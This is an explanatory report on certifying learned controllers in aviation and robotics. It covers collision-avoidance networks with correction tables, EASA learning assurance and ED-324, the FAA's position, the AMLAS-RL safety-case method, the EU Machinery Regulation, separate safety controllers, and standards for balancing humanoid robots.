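| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Advisories the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

The combined system is right at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger table. Christensen and colleagues could therefore train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. They want the network to memorise the grid, since the program never gives it any other input.

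The guarantee depends on rounding. A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the program rounds each situation to the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolate between grid points. VerticalCAS has 65 grid values for height differences between −8,000 and 8,000 feet, spaced 250 feet apart on average. Agreement with the table at each point does not show that a flight with rounded inputs is safe. Bak and Tran also rounded the inputs in their proof for ACAS Xu, but they then checked where the aircraft would go.

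The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues do the same job, so the networks may not be necessary. The safety nets also store only the best advisory, so they don't have the advantage of keeping the scores.

Size is another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xa would have about 130 million grid points for each network, 32 times as many as VerticalCAS. If there were still nine networks, with the same error rate, the corrections would take up about 7 GB. Their proposed compact storage format would reduce this to roughly 440 MB, close to the 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer.

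A safety net of this kind is possible only if the inputs form a finite list short enough to check completely and someone already knows the right answer for each. ANYmal's state and a camera image both fail the first condition. A dogfighting agent also fails the second, because its developers train it to find manoeuvres that nobody has worked out in advance.

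## Certification rules for aircraft, industrial machines and humanoid robots

Companies are already applying to put neural networks in aircraft, so certification authorities cannot wait for a working coverage measure. Aviation regulators ask for evidence about the data and the training, and so far they accept such evidence only for functions whose failure would do limited harm. The rules for industrial machines mainly cover the parts that protect people and leave the rest of the robot's control largely to the manufacturer.

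### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance, quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, tolerate small disturbances, and work on new inputs.

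Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers refine requirements down to code on one side of the V, and test their way back up to the complete system on the other. EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for data and training in a joint project in 2020, which makes a W. For a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline, the work would run roughly like this:

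1. Engineers specify how accurate the estimate must be, and in which operational design domain (ODD).
2. They write requirements for the data, such as how many images must show rain or low sun. They collect and label the images, check them, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network and record the settings, so that an auditor can trace each version to its data and its training run.
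4. They test the trained network on images that played no part in training.
5. They convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test it again on that computer, then as part of the aircraft.

The second step addresses the kind of fault TaxiNet had, since TaxiNet met its requirement far more often after training on an evenly spread sample of conditions.

The fifth step can also change what the network does. Suppose its weights lie between −1 and 1, and the onboard computer stores each as one of 256 evenly spaced values. Rounding then shifts a weight by up to 0.0039. In a unit with 256 inputs, all equal to 1, these shifts could add up to 1.0. If the rounding errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.04. EASA therefore requires developers to show that the conversion has not made the network worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues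 explain that engineers have to check this after integration, because testing the software and hardware separately cannot show it.

Records of the data and training provide some of the traceability that engineers have for written code. An auditor can find out which images a network was trained on, but not why it steers left at a particular puddle. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest guidance, reports that the agency treats the ODD as a "proxy" for the missing traceability. Developers can show that an output occurred under conditions they had declared. This is much weaker than tracing a line of code to a requirement, because a network can also be wrong under those conditions.

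### How far test results generalise

One of EASA's objectives calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do in use than in development. A simple bound comes from the test set. If n test examples are independent and come from the same conditions as real use, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ error rate on the test set + √(3 / 2n)

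With 10,000 examples, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million examples. Successive video frames are not independent, so a recording can contain far fewer independent examples than images.

A bound based on the training data has to allow for the fact that training picked the network because it did well on those data. The standard correction depends on H, the number of different networks that training could have produced:

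true error rate ≤ error rate on the training set + √((ln H + 3) / 2n)

A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln H is about 222,000. Even with a million independent training examples, the added term is 33 percentage points, which is too large to be useful in a safety case. Sharper bounds exist, but they also tend to be loose for large networks.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine such theory with extensive testing, and EASA has funded the MLEAP research project on practical methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats how to meet the objectives as still an open question, because EASA does not specify tools or processes. Applicants therefore know what kind of evidence to provide but have to negotiate how much is enough.

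### The draft aviation standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing an industry standard that could settle some of this. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. Like DO-178C, it would be a document that both European and US authorities could accept.

In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to work through. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, which lists ED-324 as a draft.

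The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, with weights that stay fixed in service, and only up to design assurance level (DAL) C. Developers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on guidance for those levels.

The limit at level C avoids much of the coverage problem, because DO-178C requires only statement coverage at that level, and a single test of a neural network practically achieves it. The draft therefore does not need a replacement for the stricter measures, but it still has to address how to find unintended functions, which is the purpose of even statement coverage.

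Testing is also more useful at level C. Under aviation guidance, the failures associated with this level should be rarer than about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate, and 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would log them in a year. Catastrophic failures have a much lower limit, which would take three billion failure-free hours to support.

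In the 2025 presentation, safety in machine learning means meeting agreed performance thresholds. A network that misreads 1% of images could therefore count as correct if the requirement allows 2%. The engineers of the surrounding system then have to make sure the aircraft tolerates those errors, including several in a row.

### A first network agreed with the FAA

The FAA has preferred to start from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company described the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed, in a formal document called an issue paper, on how this evidence could satisfy its rules.

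Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as a demonstration that learned components can be certified under existing processes. It is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but the function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage, so the agreement does not show what the FAA would accept where coverage is normally mandatory. Walking robots also have no equivalent of the conventional algorithm, which could supply the right answer for any test, as the tables do for collision avoidance.

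The FAA objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants requirements, and evidence, for six characteristics of the network itself:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- the expected error when it is used for prediction
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
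- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

This objection is reasonable. When researchers gave TaxiNet more images of the runway crossing, a sensible response to a known weakness, it did worse overall. Careful records would have documented that change but not prevented it. But measurements of a finished network only sample its behavior, and records of the data can reveal conditions that the samples left out.

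The FAA's list also uses "unintended behaviour" in a narrower sense than DO-178C does. It means the network's output for inputs outside the ODD, whereas an unintended function in a program can also appear in normal conditions. Under the FAA's scheme, a strange reaction to a common road sign would be found only as an error in the test data, so testing would miss it if no test image contained the sign.

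### Reinforcement learning in EASA's proposals

EASA is turning its guidance into rules in stages. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It applies to Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them under human oversight. These levels describe how much authority the system has, not how much harm a failure could do, as a DAL does.

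Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to specific areas of aviation.

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and consulted on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning; symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). A concept paper is not binding, but EASA uses it to prepare later rules. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed questions that an authority might ask an applicant, including how representative the datasets are and how the developers verified that the model generalises.

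For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the first question has no direct answer, because there is no fixed dataset. The policy's own actions determine which states it meets in training. An authority would have to examine the simulator that produced those states, the reward that shaped the policy's choices, and the policy's behaviour over whole runs. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, a 2024 academic paper, proposes that authorities review the choice of algorithm, the actions, the agents, the environment and the hazards. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in the second issue of their joint standard, ED-324. EUROCAE lists a draft analysis of what the standard lacks for the technique as due on 30 June 2027.

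The table shows where the aviation documents stood at the last reported date.

| Document | Status | Learning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, fixed in service, up to DAL C |
| Reinforcement learning analysis for ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | Reinforcement learning |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments (September 2026) | Supervised and unsupervised |
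| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposal, comments closed 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning |

### AMLAS-RL and the assurance argument

A safety case also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim that the system is safe. AMLAS, which the University of York developed for supervised learning, provides templates for such arguments about learned components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to trained policies as AMLAS-RL.

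The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the policy, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The largest change is in the data stage, where three plans replace the datasets. The training plan describes the simulator and how practice runs start and end. The internal test plan is for the developers. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until the policy is finished.

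Imrie and colleagues apply the four AMLAS criteria for data to the simulator. The simulator should match the inputs of the deployed system (relevance), reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy) and include the whole operating environment (completeness). The training plan should make the policy revisit states where appropriate (balance).

The example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It has energy for 250 time steps and must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions. It may spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started close to the obstacle.

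| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the developers' tests and the random verification, but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should revise its plans. The hidden verification plan exposed these failures because the developers had no opportunity to train the policy for those starts.

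The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, even where the policy passed. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true success rate between 57% and 63%, so it does not show that the rate is at least 60%. For the same reason, 57.6% in 250 trials does not clearly show a failure. The requirement for unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results are averages. If the vehicle spent 60 steps in unsafe zones in one mission out of five and 5 steps in each of the others, the average would be 16, but a fifth of the missions would break the rule.

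AMLAS-RL also requires developers to record the reward function, so a reviewer can check it. In this case, the function rewards the vehicle for each reduction in its distance to the goal. The total reward for a mission is proportional to the starting distance minus the final distance, however long the trip takes. The formula doesn't include the energy limit, and practice runs lasted up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy would last. In the developers' tests, about 32% of missions failed because the energy ran out, which accounts for four fifths of all failures.

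A reviewer would also find mistakes in the published formulas. The reward subtracts a cost, but the cost of a collision is given as −10, so the formula as printed rewards collisions. The formal requirements also swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The test results suggest that the actual programs were right. Still, such mistakes are easy to make in a reward, and a coverage tool would not detect them.

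The verification team also built a Markov chain from 5,000 further trials and used it to calculate a success rate of 60.4%. Its agreement with the tests is little extra evidence, because the chain's probabilities came from the same kind of random trial. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example on a physical robot, where the simulator will no longer match the environment perfectly.

### Learned safety functions under the EU Machinery Regulation

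Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines sold in the European Union themselves. But under the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensures a safety function. An independent body must also assess such a system when the manufacturer builds it into a machine, but need not assess the rest of the machine.

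A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Suppose a trained policy moves boxes with a robot arm, and a light curtain stops the arm when somebody reaches in. The light curtain performs the safety function, so the policy does not trigger the special assessment. If the manufacturer replaces the light curtain with a camera and a network that recognises people, the network performs the safety function and probably triggers the assessment.

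The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which networks the term covers. A manufacturer could argue that it excludes a network with frozen weights, because such a network does not change in service. On that reading, the rule would miss most of the networks that companies sell, even though they are as opaque as ones that continue to learn.

Other requirements apply to self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy, whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure these data are kept for a year. None of these rules specifies how much testing of a network the independent assessor should accept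 as enough.

### The separate safety controller

Most manufacturers can avoid the question of how to assure learned software by keeping it out of the safety functions. This is practical under ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, because its 2025 edition sets requirements for functions such as stopping the robot and limiting its speed but lets manufacturers choose how the robot plans ordinary movements.

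ABB's SafeMove is a commercial example of run-time assurance for factory robots. This safety controller monitors the position and speed of an ABB robot and, as a backup, stops it if it exceeds the limits an engineer has configured. The check works the same way whether a written program or a neural network commanded the movement.

Designers calculate the protective distance from how long the robot takes to stop. They commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If a scanner takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the scanner must react when the person is at least

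1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 metres

from the danger, plus an allowance for outstretched arms and measurement errors. The designer measures the stopping time at the highest speed and load the safety controller permits, so retraining the policy does not change the distance.

Safety functions in industrial robots often have to meet performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and they control programming mistakes through reviews and tests. A neural network that overlooks a person in a dark coat fits neither category well, because the hardware still works and the code contains no programming mistake. A manufacturer would have to estimate how often such images occur in use, which is the same statistical problem as in aviation.

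The separate controller protects people only from dangers it can measure. SafeMove can keep an arm slow and inside its work area, but it cannot detect from speed and position that the gripper is holding a knife by the wrong end.

### Robots that fall without power

A humanoid cannot rely on the same design, because it may fall when the power goes off. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. BSI, the British standards body, cites these gaps as the reason for a new standard, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels.

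ISO's page listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, though some accounts treat it as already published. A year earlier, the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1* listed it as a working draft, one stage before. Committee drafts normally go through further rounds of comment and voting before publication. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the future standard as a European one.

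The draft's published abstract does not mention machine learning, although trained controllers are now common in walking robots. It limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The standard does not cover robots in homes or robots whose speed and direction a person controls continuously. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

Balance is the hard case for such a standard. If people work next to a humanoid, its balance keeps it from falling on them, so there is a strong argument that balancing is a safety function. If the balance controller is a trained policy, that safety function contains a learned component, and the manufacturer may need the independent assessment that the Machinery Regulation requires. A hand-written backup controller could take over when the robot is close to falling, but only if it can recover from every state in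 which the monitor hands over control.

If a fence keeps people out of reach of a falling robot, the manufacturer does not have to rely on the policy to protect them. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that means keeping people at least 1.7 metres away, and further if the robot is moving or carrying something. But many of the jobs proposed for humanoids are in spaces that people also use.

### Caution and what it excludes

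One argument for these limits is that nobody has a tested substitute for structural coverage, and trials alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical functions. Starting with functions at levels C and D also lets authorities gain experience where mistakes do less harm. Some applications can do without a network, too. Collision avoidance, for example, can use decision diagrams instead.

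Critics can reply that the rules exclude controllers for how they were trained, whatever the risk. Under the first issue of ED-324, a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is out of scope even at level D, where its failure would matter little. The best walking robots and the agents that fly the X-62A depend on this technique. (Civil certification rules do not bind the military, which is one reason such agents fly there first.)

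A developer could also get around the boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning by running a policy trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator, recording ten million pairs of states and actions, and training a second network on them with supervised learning. The second network would qualify by its training method, but it would have learned the first one's mistakes. A careful assessor would ask who had checked that the recorded actions were right, and would end up examining the reinforcement learning anyway. This suggests that authorities should decide based on the available evidence about a controller and the harm it could do, with the training method as only one consideration.

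Another objection is that certification traditionally counts the accidents a system might cause but gives no credit for those it prevents. Suppose one type of accident happens ten times per million flights, and a learned assistant would prevent six of them but cause one new one. The total would fall to five, yet a reviewer who looks only at the new accident might reject the assistant. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Issue 03 proposes that a system with a proven net benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures.

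The principle is reasonable, but the benefit is hard to prove. Even with no improvement, a million flights would produce five or fewer such accidents about 7% of the time. The blog post also describes a plan to collect experience in "shadow operations". If the system only monitors while people control the aircraft, its mistakes never affect its later inputs. Such a trial can show whether a perception network recognises a runway at dusk, but it reveals much less about a controller, because nobody finds out where the controller's actions would have taken the aircraft.
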